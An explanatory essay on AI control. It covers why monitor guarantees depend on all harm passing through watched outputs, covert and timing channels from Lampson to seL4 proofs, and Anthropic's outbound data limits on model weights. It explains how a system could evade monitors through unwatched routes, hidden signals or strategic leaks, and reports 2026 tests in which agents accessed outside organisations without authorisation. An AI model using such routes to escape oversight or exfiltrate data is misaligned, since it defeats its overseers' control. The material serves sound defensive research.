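# Channels outside the monitored boundary in AI control

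## What a monitored boundary promises

AI control is the branch of AI safety concerned with preventing harm from an AI system even if the system is trying to cause it. "Trying" here describes behaviour, meaning that the system's actions tend towards the harm and adjust when something stands in the way. Researchers in alignment, a neighbouring branch, try to give AI systems acceptable aims, and control measures are designed for the possibility that this has failed without anyone noticing. A company might have a second program read all the code that an AI system writes before anyone runs it, or cut the system off from the internet, or require an employee's signature on every payment.

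The word "control" also has a wider sense. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment of the evidence on general-purpose AI for policymakers, defines it as "the ability to influence the behaviour of a system in a desired way", which includes stopping the system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, similarly describes engineering control as keeping a running system on course despite disturbances, often by using feedback, as a thermostat does for a room. It then distinguishes the harder problem of controlling highly capable systems that may work against the mechanisms that hold them. Unlike an ordinary disturbance, such a system might look for flaws in its controls. AI control in the narrow sense is about this harder problem.

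### Monitor, boundary and channel

Most control schemes rely on monitoring. A monitor is a person or program that examines an AI system's outputs and can block or report them. It may be a filter, an event log or an anomaly detector. Some monitors also examine the system's inputs, its internal computations or its chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. When a monitor raises an alarm, the operator can log the event, remove the content or shut the system down.

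The monitored boundary is the set of outputs the monitor sees. For a chatbot, it may be the text of the replies. For an agent, which uses software tools to carry out tasks over many steps, it may be the commands the agent issues and the files it changes.

A channel is any route by which a system can affect something outside it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the word in this sense when discussing how an AI system might escape human control. According to the report, how much harm a system could do depends partly on its access, meaning "the resources and channels through which an AI system can affect the world". The examples range from an internet connection to personal conversations with users.

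Operators draw the monitored boundary, but they have to discover which channels exist, so the boundary can miss some. One way to keep the channels inside it is sandboxing, which means running the system in a closed environment that limits how it can act on anything else. This makes oversight much easier, but nobody can fully sandbox a system whose job is to act directly in the world.

### The condition inside the guarantee

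Suppose that a developer tests a monitor and announces that it misses 1% of harmful outputs. The reassurance that people take from this figure depends on a short argument:

1. The monitor lets through at most 1% of the harmful outputs that it examines.
2. Any harm that the system causes must pass through an output that the monitor examines.
3. Therefore at most 1% of the system's harmful effects get past the monitor.

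The argument is valid, but the developer's tests support only premise 1. A developer can plant ten thousand known bad outputs and count how many the monitor misses, but will learn nothing about premise 2, because the developer put all of them in front of the monitor. The tests establish that if harm must pass through the watched outputs, then the monitor's miss rate limits the harm, and every guarantee about a monitored boundary has this conditional form.

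Premise 2 can hold for one harm and fail for another. Suppose an AI system writes software for a company, engineers review all the code, and nothing else leaves the machine. To delete the company's database, the system would have to get destructive code past the reviewers, so the premise is close to true for that harm. But the system might instead leak a password to an outsider who can read the published program. Working, useful code could carry the password in details that no reviewer has reason to question, so the same monitor at the same boundary offers much less protection against the leak.

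The cost of a false premise is easy to calculate. Let *m* be the monitor's miss rate and *u* the share of harmful effects that take an unwatched route. The monitor has no chance of catching those, so

overall miss rate = (1 − *u*) × *m* + *u*.

If *m* is 1% and *u* is 5%, the overall miss rate is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.0595, or about 6%. Of 10,000 harmful effects, 9,500 go through the monitor, which misses 95, and the other 500 bypass it. The total of 595 misses is about six times what the advertised 1% rate would give. A better monitor would not catch the 500 that bypass it, which make up 84% of the misses.

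| Change to the scheme | *m* | *u* | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 5% | 5.95% |
| Monitor twice as accurate | 0.5% | 5% | 5.48% |
| Second, independent monitor on the same outputs | 0.01% | 5% | 5.01% |
| Perfect monitor | 0% | 5% | 5.00% |
| Half as many effects take the unwatched route | 1% | 2.5% | 3.48% |

The line for the second monitor shows a limit of defence in depth, the practice of stacking several independent safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. AI developers often use it because no single safeguard is reliable, but it works only against failures that the layers do not share. Two monitors on the same outputs may err independently and still have the same blind spot, so the overall rate cannot fall below 5% however many monitors the developer adds. The monitor's own errors become the larger part of the problem only when the unwatched share drops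 below about 1%.

The formula is crude because it counts every unmonitored effect as a miss, even though a customer or an auditor may notice some of them later, and because it gives trivial harms the same weight as disasters. If all the effects that bypass the monitor are minor, 6% is too high a measure of the problem.

The 5% cannot be estimated from the monitor's logs, which cover only monitored activity. Estimating *u* requires other evidence, such as complaints, audits or accident records. Even *m* is hard to estimate in practice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, products in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, but computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

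### When the system can choose its route

The 6% figure is an average over a fixed mix of routes. Assuming a fixed mix is reasonable for accidents, because software bugs don't move to parts of a program that nobody inspects. If 5% of last year's faults took an unwatched route, about 5% of next year's probably will too.

AI control deals with systems that may be trying to cause harm. If *p*ᵢ is the share of harmful attempts that take route *i*, and *m*ᵢ is the chance that an attempt on that route goes uncaught, the overall miss rate is the sum of *p*ᵢ × *m*ᵢ over all routes. Circumstances set the shares for accidents, but a system that can choose its route sets them itself. It can maximize the overall miss rate by putting every attempt on the route with the highest *m*ᵢ, which makes the overall rate equal to that *m*ᵢ. With a 1% miss rate on one watched route and 100% on one unwatched route,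 the system can raise the overall miss rate to 100% by using only the unwatched route.

That is the worst case, and a real system may fall short of it. The system may have no information about which outputs the monitor covers, or the unmonitored route may be too slow, too narrow or too rarely available for the harm in question. If the monitor misses 1% of the attempts it covers and half of all attempts bypass it, the overall miss rate is 50.5%. But the share that bypasses the monitor can also grow in response to it. If a developer cuts the monitor's miss rate from 1% to 0.1%, and the system's use of the unmonitored route rises from 5% to 10% as a result, the overall miss rate rises from 5.95% to 10.09%, even though the monitor's published figure improves tenfold.

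All of this can happen without a scheming AI if some process favours whatever the monitor fails to catch, as training can. Casper and Mindermann warn that using a monitor's outputs as a training signal risks making the monitor less reliable, because the training rewards harmful behaviour that escapes the monitor as well as good behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contains the same warning, and adds that monitoring safeguards prevent many unintentional harms but are weaker against attacks optimised to defeat them. These findings concern *m*, the rate of error on watched outputs, but there is no obvious reason why the same pressure would not also affect *u*.

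Models now regularly identify test prompts as tests, so the mix of routes that researchers measure in the laboratory may differ from the mix in ordinary use, even when the researchers can observe every route.

### Three routes past the monitor

Premise 2 can fail through hidden signals, human readers and physical effects. In each case, the monitor may see every output and still find no sign of harm. In the arithmetic, a harmful effect counts as unwatched if nothing the monitor sees distinguishes it from a harmless one.

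Hidden signals include steganography, which is hiding a message so that an observer does not notice it exists. They also include covert channels, which are routes that carry information though they were not built to, such as the varying speed of a computer that two programs share. A hidden signal only works if a receiver can make use of it. Where such a receiver exists, reading the visible text more closely may not help.

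An AI's output can cause harm through a human reader without containing a hidden message, because the reader may simply believe what it says and act on it. Experiments on persuasion can test how far AI conversation changes what people do, but people also follow automated advice that isn't designed to persuade them. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated systems without enough scrutiny. In aviation and similar work, it has led people to overlook problems that an automated system failed to flag, and to act on its wrong advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants worked on an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI.

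This bias can raise both *u* and *m*, because readers are a channel and many control schemes also use a person as the monitor. To screen for the resulting harm, a monitor would have to predict what a reader will do with a text, which is much harder than judging whether the text itself is dangerous.

The physical effects of an output also depend on the state of the world. A command to brake gently is right on a dry road with nothing ahead but wrong when a child has stepped off the kerb. A monitor that reads only the command cannot distinguish the two cases. Adding cameras would widen the boundary, but it would still exclude whatever the cameras do not capture.

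### Five kinds of guarantee

A bound on a monitor's errors is one kind of assurance among several, and the others depend on different conditions.

An *inspection guarantee* is a bound on how often harmful outputs get past the monitor. Airport testers measure something similar when they send dummy weapons through the baggage scanner and count how many the staff miss. The resulting rate applies only to bags on the belt, so it doesn't cover a parcel that someone passes over the perimeter fence. Casper and Mindermann describe such a proposal for AI agents. A separate AI system that makes predictions and takes no actions itself would estimate the probability that an agent's next step breaks a safety rule, and would block the step if the risk were too high. They write that some versions could guarantee the detection of unsafe actions with quantitative error bounds. Such a bound would be a great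 advance on present monitors, but it would still apply only to actions the agent submits for checking.

An *isolation guarantee* is a proof that nothing the system does changes what a protected party observes. Two houses with entirely separate water supplies are isolated. If they share a pipe, a bath in one weakens the shower in the other, and the neighbours could slowly send each other messages by turning a tap. Isolation makes inspection unnecessary because no message arrives, but the proof has to cover everything the two sides share. Such proofs use formal verification, which shows mathematically that a program has a stated property. Casper and Mindermann suggest that researchers could apply it to the software that contains an AI system, among other things. They add that present methods cannot give strong assurance about the behaviour of the most advanced AI systems themselves. This limitation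 matters less for isolation, because a proof about the container can treat the system inside as capable of anything.

Where some communication has to remain, a monitored boundary may still offer a *capacity guarantee*, an upper limit on how much information can leave, whatever the content. A form with ten tick-boxes and no room for writing can carry at most ten bits, or 1,024 different messages, however it is filled in. This limit protects long secrets much better than short ones, because a single box is enough to send "yes" to someone waiting for the answer.

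A *model-based guarantee* is a proof that harm cannot occur in a stated mathematical model of the world. For example, a railway timetable can be used to prove that if every train runs on time, no two trains will ever be on the same stretch of single track at once. If a train runs late, the proof no longer applies, even if it contains no errors. Proofs about AI models have the same weakness because they assume that models are used under the same conditions in which they were tested. Researchers also cannot yet scale these proofs to large models.

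An *outcome guarantee* is a statistical bound on harm, based on measured results in the world. For example, a bus company that has run 3,000 trips without injuring anyone can state with 95% confidence that its injury rate is below one in 1,000 trips. If the true risk were one injury in 1,000 trips, the chance of no injuries in 3,000 trips would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. The bound covers injuries however they come about, because the company counts injured passengers rather than suspicious events. It depends on full reporting and on future trips being like past ones. It also requires a large number of trips, which makes it poorly suited to harms that must not happen even once.

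### The test incidents of 2026

Most channels from a chatbot that only answers questions pass through the person reading its answers. Agents have many more channels because they act directly on the systems people connect them to. Companies have been releasing agents at a rapidly growing rate since 2025, and developers also use their most capable models internally before outsiders can examine them. In the summer of 2026, three organisations disclosed that agents had acted on outside parties during tests.

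OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said on 21 July that models in a security test had reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, as Fatimah reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026). Nine days later, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that a review of 141,006 test runs had found three incidents of unauthorised access to outside organisations, in tests where internet access was open by mistake. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately allowed internet access in 122 runs, and agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

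The channel in all three cases was the ordinary internet, which an operator can at least name in advance. If a monitored boundary can fail to cover even that channel, less visible routes deserve more suspicion. Anthropic's figures come to one incident in about 47,000 runs, and AISI's to unsanctioned action in about one run in twelve. A pooled average would describe neither organisation's tests, because the rates depend heavily on the task, the models and the access that the testers allowed.

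The European Commission's AI Office has had enforcement powers under the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarised a Euronews report in October, according to which OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the office documents, and the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, did not name the companies, but said that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models. One of the topics is whether those models run in environments that they cannot break out of, which is a question about premise 2 of the argument about monitors.

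As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation. Bloomberg's sources, described as people familiar with the matter, said it was preparing to investigate both OpenAI and Anthropic and could begin in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Fines under the Act can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. Lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both companies' agents were being tested at the time. But Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

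## The confined program, from Lampson's 1973 note to the seL4 proof

Computer scientists were asking how to build an environment that keeps a program from leaking data half a century before regulators put a similar question to AI companies. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson, then a researcher at Xerox in Palo Alto, described a customer who runs someone else's program, which he called the service. The service needs the customer's private data to do its work, but the customer wants none of that data to reach the service's owner.

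Lampson distinguished the risk that a program leaks a customer's information from the ordinary risk that it does bad work. A customer who gets wrong answers can show them when asking for a refund. A leak usually leaves no trace, and the answers may still be perfect.

Lampson required a confinement scheme to contain any program, including one built to escape, although a program that normally works might fail when confined. Isolation is attractive for AI control because nobody would need to understand the confined program to trust the arrangement.

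### The bill and other leaks

Lampson sorted the possible leaks into storage channels, legitimate channels and covert channels. A service uses a storage channel when it writes data somewhere its owner can read, such as a file. Some storage is hard to recognise. For example, an operating system that stops two programs from using one file at the same time must record which files are in use, and that record can also carry information. Lampson thought fairly simple techniques would block these channels once somebody had found them all.

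A legitimate channel is one that the service needs for its business. Lampson's example was the bill, because the service's owner must get a copy. If the service may charge any amount from $0.00 to $999.99, there are 100,000 possible amounts, so a single bill can carry log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits. That is enough to leak a four-digit PIN, which takes about 13.3 bits, and an auditor who sees a charge of $412.37 has no reason to object to it. If the customer insists on a list of four fixed prices, each bill can carry at most two bits.

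Lampson's example of a covert channel was the load on a shared computer. A service that computes heavily slows down the other programs on the machine, and one of those programs may belong to the service's owner. The signal is noisy because many things affect a computer's speed, but as long as the service has any effect, codes from information theory can get a message through reliably, though at a lower rate.

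Later writers usually count storage channels as covert too, and use the term "timing channel" for covert channels that work through delays and speeds.

### Isolation and masking

The simplest of Lampson's rules is total isolation, under which a confined program calls no other program. It must also keep no memory between runs, or it could hand over the data the next time its owner ran it. Total isolation is sufficient, but Lampson dismissed it as impractical. Even reading a file or taking turns on the processor involves the supervisor, which we would now call the operating system.

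A weaker rule lets a confined program call other programs if each is either confined or trusted. Nobody can confine the supervisor, so the customer has to trust it, and the scheme depends on how well the supervisor is written.

For bills and system load, Lampson proposed masking, in which the customer determines everything the service puts into those channels. The customer works out the bill from a published tariff and sends it along with the job, as companies do with purchase orders. The service's owner can refuse the job but cannot change the sum. The owner must refuse before the service reads the data, because otherwise accepting or refusing is itself a one-bit message. For system load, the supervisor holds the service to a pattern of use the customer has specified, if necessary by slowing it down or adding pointless disk accesses. With masking, nobody has to judge whether a bill looks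 suspicious, because a bill the service cannot influence carries no information from it.

Someone still has to list the channels, and Lampson doubted that there was any rigorous way to find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. For the sake of argument, he took the note's six examples as a sufficient list. His conclusion that the rules confine the program therefore depends on there being no other channels, and a monitor's miss rate is conditional in the same way.

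According to Purdue University's lecture slides *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels*, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency. The access rules that military systems already used would deal with storage channels if someone identified every object in which a program could store data, which was difficult but feasible. Closing covert channels, however, seemed to impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty", and might be impossible wherever programs share physical resources.

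As a remedy, Lipner considered giving each program only a virtual clock that advanced with the program's own activity, so that it could not detect when another program had slowed it down. But the people using the computer have their own sense of time, which no operating system controls.

The slides also describe a later method, by Richard Kemmerer, for making the list that Lampson needed. The analyst makes a table with a row for each resource in the system and a column for each basic operation, then marks which operations read each resource and which modify it. A resource that one program can change and another can observe is a possible channel. This is far more orderly than thinking up examples, but it misses channels that use a resource the analyst left out of the table.

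### Grading leaks by the second

Lampson had mentioned that customers who could tolerate some leakage could take the less demanding option of limiting the capacity of the covert channels. The US government adopted this approach when it began to certify computers for secret work. The Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1983), known as the Orange Book, included a guideline on how fast a covert channel may leak data.

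The guideline classed a covert channel as high-bandwidth if it could carry more than 100 bits per second. That was roughly the speed of many computer terminals at the time, and it seemed wrong to call a computer secure if secrets could leave it as fast as ordinary output. Channels below one bit per second were acceptable in most settings, because they were often built deep into a system's design and removing them could be very expensive. The guideline also called for the ability to audit channels faster than one bit in ten seconds, where possible. It presented these thresholds as a trade-off, because techniques that slow a covert channel tend to slow legitimate users as well.

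Some arithmetic shows which secrets these thresholds protect.

| Secret | At 100 bits per second | At 1 bit per second | At 1 bit in 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no answer (1 bit) | 0.01 seconds | 1 second | 10 seconds |
| An encryption key (256 bits) | 2.6 seconds | 4 minutes | 43 minutes |
| A database of one gigabyte | 2.5 years | 254 years | 2,535 years |

A channel slow enough to be called "acceptable" would take centuries to leak a large database but only minutes to leak an encryption key. Limiting the rate also doesn't limit the total, so a channel of one bit per second can carry about four megabytes in a year. A cap on all the data leaving a system would limit that total.

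Another objection to counting bits is that some bits do more damage than others. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, returns to Lampson's bill and supposes that a complicated proprietary program produces it, so the customer can no longer calculate it. Masking is then unavailable, and the customer can only limit how much each bill reveals. Suppose also that the service and its owner are both AI agents capable of planning. Because they share a good deal of knowledge about the world, both can work out which fact in the customer's file would do the most damage, such as whether the customer is likely to default on a loan, and the bill has to carry only the answer.

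Schroeder de Witt contrasts this with an ordinary program, which has no reason to leak a credit score rather than some arbitrary part of the record. That contrast seems too strong, since a dishonest owner could have written the preference into the code. An AI agent, however, can choose what to leak after it has seen the data, without any arrangement in advance.

The paper gives three conditions, any one of which would restore the link between bits and harm: the sender is incapable of strategy, the sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge to settle on a damaging fact, or the channel's capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most damaging fact, meaning the average information gained by learning it. Ordinary capacity limits often meet the third condition when the harm is spread over a long record. But a yes-or-no fact that is equally likely either way has an entropy of only one bit,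 and a diagnosis that applies to one person in a hundred has an entropy of about 0.08 bits. To protect facts like these, a limit would have to close the channel almost completely.

### A definition of no leak

Proving that a system has no leak requires a definition of a leak. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) supplied one that is still in use. It defines a property called noninterference: one group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second can see.

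The symbols need a machine with a starting state, some users and some commands. Let *w* be a sequence of commands, each labelled with the user who gave it. Let *w* − *G* be the same sequence after deleting every command that came from group *G*. Let view(*w*, *u*) be what the machine shows user *u* after carrying out *w* from the starting state. Then *G* does not interfere with group *G′* if

view(*w*, *u*) = view(*w* − *G*, *u*) for every sequence *w* and every user *u* in *G′*.

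The equation compares the machine's actual history with a hypothetical one in which *G* never used it. If anyone in *G′* could ever use the output to distinguish the two, the machine does not satisfy the equation.

A two-line billing program shows how the test works. A secret starts at 0, and the customer can set it to 1. The owner can give the command "run" and sees only the bill.

```
bill := 10
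if secret = 1 then bill := 11
```

Let *w* be the sequence in which the customer sets the secret to 1 and the owner then runs the program. The owner sees a bill of 11. If we delete the customer's command from *w*, the secret stays 0 and the owner sees a bill of 10. Because the two views differ, the customer interferes with the owner. Neither line copies the secret into the bill, and both amounts are plausible prices, so a person checking bills would find nothing wrong.

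Suppose the second line is instead `if secret = 1 then note := 11`, where only the customer can see the note. Every run sets the bill to 10, and nothing the customer does can change it. The owner therefore sees a blank bill before the first run and a bill of 10 afterward, with or without the customer's commands. The two views match for every possible sequence of commands, so the program passes.

Yet the corrected program has one more step to run when the secret is 1, so it may take slightly longer. An owner with a precise enough clock could learn the secret from the delay. The equation misses this because the view includes the bill but not when it arrives. Goguen and Meseguer assumed that the output function covers all the information the system gives its users. They acknowledged that users can presumably learn things in other ways, which they did not try to describe. Noninterference replaces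 Lampson's list of channels with a list of things an observer can see, and a proof does not rule out leaks through anything missing from that second list.

The definition does not require information flow to be transitive. A policy may let information pass from A to B and from B to C, but not directly from A to C. Rushby (1992) developed a theory of such policies in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*. If A is an AI system, B its monitor and C the outside world, a proof that a computer enforces the policy would establish that, within the proof's model of the computer, the system's outputs reach the world only through the monitor. A developer cannot establish this premise by testing the monitor. The proof would not cover what the monitor lets through.

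### The seL4 proof

For three decades, most proofs of this type were about models of operating systems, and a careful argument in words had to connect the model to the real code. In 2013, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues reported in *seL4* a proof that applies to the code itself. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that decides which program may use which memory and when. It consists of 8,830 lines of C.

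The proof concerns a computer that seL4 has divided into partitions, each with its own programs and memory. A policy specifies which partitions may send information to which others. Murray and colleagues assumed that all the programs are malicious and cooperate with each other. They also assumed that the attacker knows the code and configuration of the entire system and lacks only the contents of the other partitions.

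The theorem is a variant of noninterference. It concerns two possible states of the machine that agree on the contents of a partition *p*, the contents of every partition that the policy allows to send to *p*, directly or through others, and the state of the scheduler. Everything else may differ. If the machine runs for the same number of steps from each state, the contents of *p* will still agree, so no secret held elsewhere can have affected *p*. The theorem allows *p* to know that other partitions exist or have had their turn, because seL4 runs them on a fixed timetable that every partition may know.

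Murray and colleagues proved the information-flow property for a specification simpler than the C code. They then extended it to the C code using an earlier proof, which took about 25 person-years and had shown that the code does only what the specification allows. Their work took 51 person-months, and a computer checked every step. They estimated that this approach saved about nine-tenths of the work of reasoning about the C code line by line.

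The proof also served as part of the search for channels, which Lampson thought could not be made rigorous. A step of the proof would fail if the kernel let one partition observe something about another. Several steps failed, and some of the channels responsible surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. One arose from the way the kernel deletes shared objects, and another from its handling of interrupts, the signals devices send to get the processor's attention. Murray and colleagues closed both by restricting how the system may be configured. They then had to prove that the restriction was enough to close the first channel and that disabling interrupts was enough to close the second.

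The guarantee depends on a good deal that lies outside the theorem:

- The compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 450 lines of assembly code all have to work correctly.
- The computer has a single processor and sits in a physically secure place.
- Devices cannot write directly to memory, and the only interrupt in use is the timer's.
- The partitions cannot communicate through external devices.

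Later work has weakened some of these assumptions. Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a proof that the kernel's binary code, which the processor runs, correctly implements the C code. The assumption about hardware is harder to remove. Murray and colleagues give the example of a new processor with extra registers that the kernel neither reads nor clears. The registers could carry data from one partition to the next, and the proof might still hold because the hardware model does not include them.

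Large AI models also run on clusters of chips that depend on direct memory access, a setting far from the one the seL4 proof was intended for. A kernel like seL4 could more plausibly protect a small computer that connects the cluster to the outside world than the cluster itself.

The proof also does not cover timing channels. Its model of the machine represents time only as a count of timer ticks, so it omits delays within a tick. Murray and colleagues wrote that timing channels certainly exist in seL4, for example through shared caches, the small fast memories that hold recently used data. They argued that nobody could fully eliminate these channels on modern commodity hardware, and that developers could at best reduce their bandwidth to suit the risk. For timing, then, the strongest proof available at the time for a general-purpose kernel still left the same compromise as the Orange Book.

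### Time protection

Operating systems already keep programs out of each other's memory. *Time Protection* (2018), by Ge, Yarom and colleagues, proposed that operating systems should also prevent one program from affecting how fast another runs, which it treated as an open problem.

Ge and colleagues built their method into seL4 and tested it on two common families of processor. The kernel divides the larger caches among the partitions, so that none can push out another's data. Whenever the processor switches partitions, the kernel flushes the state it cannot divide by overwriting it with fixed contents. It then waits until a fixed time has passed before starting the next partition, because the length of the flush could reveal what the previous partition had been doing. This wait puts into practice Lampson's enforcement rule, under which the supervisor may slow a program down to keep a channel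 uninformative.

Time protection cannot be complete on present hardware, according to *Time Protection*, the project page of Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind much of this work. Processors contain state that the operating system cannot adequately clear or divide. In *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (2022), Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues therefore designed a new processor instruction, fence.t, which clears the vulnerable state and makes the time a context switch takes independent of what ran before. They built three versions for an open processor design and ran them with an experimental seL4. A task group for RISC-V, the open standard behind that processor, is considering whether to adopt the instruction.

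The proofs have progressed more slowly than the engineering. *Formalising the Prevention of Microarchitectural Timing Channels by OSes* (Sison, Buckley and colleagues, 2023) defined time protection precisely and proved it for a generic model of an operating system. A companion paper, *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023), described how to connect such a result to the existing seL4 proofs. The work stopped when the grant ran out and resumed in 2025 with German government funding.

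In September 2026 Rob Sison of the University of New South Wales reported on progress to the annual seL4 conference. The original plan, according to *Where are we with Time Protection* (Sison, 2026), was for the specification to keep a running record of every memory address the kernel touches. The record changed in more than 125 places, which broke at least 685 steps in the old proofs, beyond those the team had already repaired. The new approach, which builds on *Updating L4v Invariants to Aid Time Protection Proofs* (Nair, 2025), avoids most of this breakage by using a fixed set of permitted addresses and showing that the kernel's references never point outside it. The proof for the specification was still in progress in September, and the proof for the C code depends on it, so seL4's defence against timing channels has been tested but not yet proved to work.

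Sison also described a problem with one-way communication, which any useful system needs because total isolation is as impractical as it was in 1973. Suppose one partition may send data to a second but must learn nothing in return. If they share memory, the second partition can change what is in the cache just by reading, and the first can notice the difference in speed. Varun Sethu, a student in the group, compared the available remedies. Copying the data between separate memories removed the return channel but added roughly 19 to 34% overhead for each page of memory. The alternative was to keep the shared memory, reserve part of the cache for it and clear that part at each switch. This wasted scarce cache space, and without a true flush the kernel had to clear the cache by loading other data into it, which still leaked once the shared area exceeded a certain size.

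The penalty Lipner called "unreasonable" has now been measured, at least for this one operation, and many designers would accept it to protect a valuable secret. The group has since moved to an experimental processor whose cache the kernel can divide and flush piece by piece. It was still adding the fixed waiting times when Sison spoke.

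## Anthropic's limits on outbound data

An AI company cannot isolate a model that answers customers, but it can limit how much data leaves the computers where the model runs. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It adopted the safeguards as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them.

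Some of the safeguards concern what the model tells people, and the rest are there to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines, without the developer's filters or monitors. Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls to prevent such theft, many of them familiar from other companies, such as requiring a second person to approve any employee's access to the weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) singles out the limits on outbound data as a more unusual, "experimental" control.

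Anthropic limits how fast data can flow out of the environments that hold its model weights. The limits also make theft easier to notice, because the weights are so large that copying them out quickly would cause unusual traffic, which security systems can then block. To set the limits, Anthropic had to work out how data was leaving its systems, which is a start on the list of channels that Lampson doubted anyone could complete.

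### Size divided by rate

Let *S* be the size of the weights in the smallest form that is still worth stealing, and let *R* be the most data that may leave in a day. After *t* days, at most *R* × *t* has left. The thief needs all of *S*, so

minimum time to remove the weights = *S* / *R*.

If the weights take up one terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) and the cap is one gigabyte a day, removing them takes at least 1,000 days. A thief who started when Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025 would finish in February 2028. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report refers to "multi-terabyte" weights, and three terabytes would take more than eight years under the same cap. Anthropic's descriptions of the control include neither the permitted rate nor an exact size, so these figures illustrate the method and are not estimates of the company's security.

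The calculation depends on the amount of data, not its content. A monitor that inspects outgoing traffic has to distinguish stolen weights from a customer's answer, and a good disguise can defeat it. A meter that only counts bytes avoids this problem, because encrypting the weights or splitting them into small pieces doesn't reduce their total size. Hiding them in innocent-looking text slows the theft. If only one bit in a hundred carries stolen data, the 1,000 days become 100,000, or about 274 years. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the text that language models write, points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes by any method.

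This capacity guarantee holds only under certain conditions, one of which is that the thief cannot raise the limit. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for protecting models against the most capable attackers, therefore calls for hardware to enforce the limit. A physical limit still holds after an attacker has defeated the other safeguards, even if nobody has noticed the theft.

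Anthropic describes its controls as network-level restrictions that make large-scale theft "more time-consuming and detectable". In 2025, it aimed to lower outbound data rates over time until a thief would find it very difficult to finish before someone noticed. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) cites Anthropic as using outbound limits "as a form of strong guarantees", a stronger claim than Anthropic's own wording.

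On Anthropic's account, the cap slows a theft to give the security team time to detect it. If the team could be sure of discovering any theft within 30 days, one terabyte of weights would be safe under any cap below about 33 gigabytes a day. But it would be hard to be sure of that. A slow theft causes less unusual traffic than a fast one, so detection is least reliable when the cap allows the most time for it.

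Slowing a theft has some value even if nobody detects it. Anthropic had already released three newer Opus models by February 2026, so a thief who finished copying the 2025 model in 2028 would have a badly outdated model, which would be much less useful to a commercial rival. Delay offers less protection against biological weapons, since a model that could help someone make one in 2025 could still do so in 2028.

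### What fits into a gigabyte

A cap of one gigabyte a day protects model weights only because they are very large. It still allows about 93,000 bits per second, more than 900 times the rate at which the Orange Book classed a covert channel as high-bandwidth.

A conversation of 1,900 words takes up about 11,500 bytes, at a little over six bytes a word. The daily allowance of one gigabyte therefore holds roughly 87,000 such conversations. The cap does nothing to prevent any one of them from persuading a reader to empty a bank account, though a limit on the length of each message might make the text less persuasive.

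The limits are hardly better at preventing harms that take many conversations. The experts Anthropic consulted thought that a model could contribute to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons mostly by helping with slow processes, over repeated interactions. But work that takes a person months can involve very little data. A hundred conversations of 1,900 words each come to 1.15 megabytes, which a cap of one gigabyte a day lets through in under two minutes.

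For these harms, ASL-3 relies on classifiers, which are monitors that block a narrow range of dangerous content. The outbound limits provide no backup when the classifiers fail, because a cap sized to protect the weights would not stop this kind of misuse. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's second risk report, describes how the traffic of outside contractors who gave feedback on the models ran without the classifiers that block biological content from May 2025 until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they made some 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

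Copying a model's abilities falls between these cases. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another. A rival that does this without permission can gain much of what makes the weights worth stealing without taking the weights. According to the same commentary, Anthropic counts such an attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and the copy gets measurably better at high-risk tasks. If each transcript were as short as the conversation above, 10,000 of them would come to 115 megabytes, or less than three hours' allowance. Transcripts of agents at work are probably much longer, but even at a hundred times the length, 10,000 would fit within twelve days' allowance.

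The formula is still correct here, because it concerns one particular file, which the rival does not need. Defences against distillation have to change what the outputs contain or who receives them. For example, Anthropic summarises its models' reasoning before customers see it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%.

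### Smaller models and busier services

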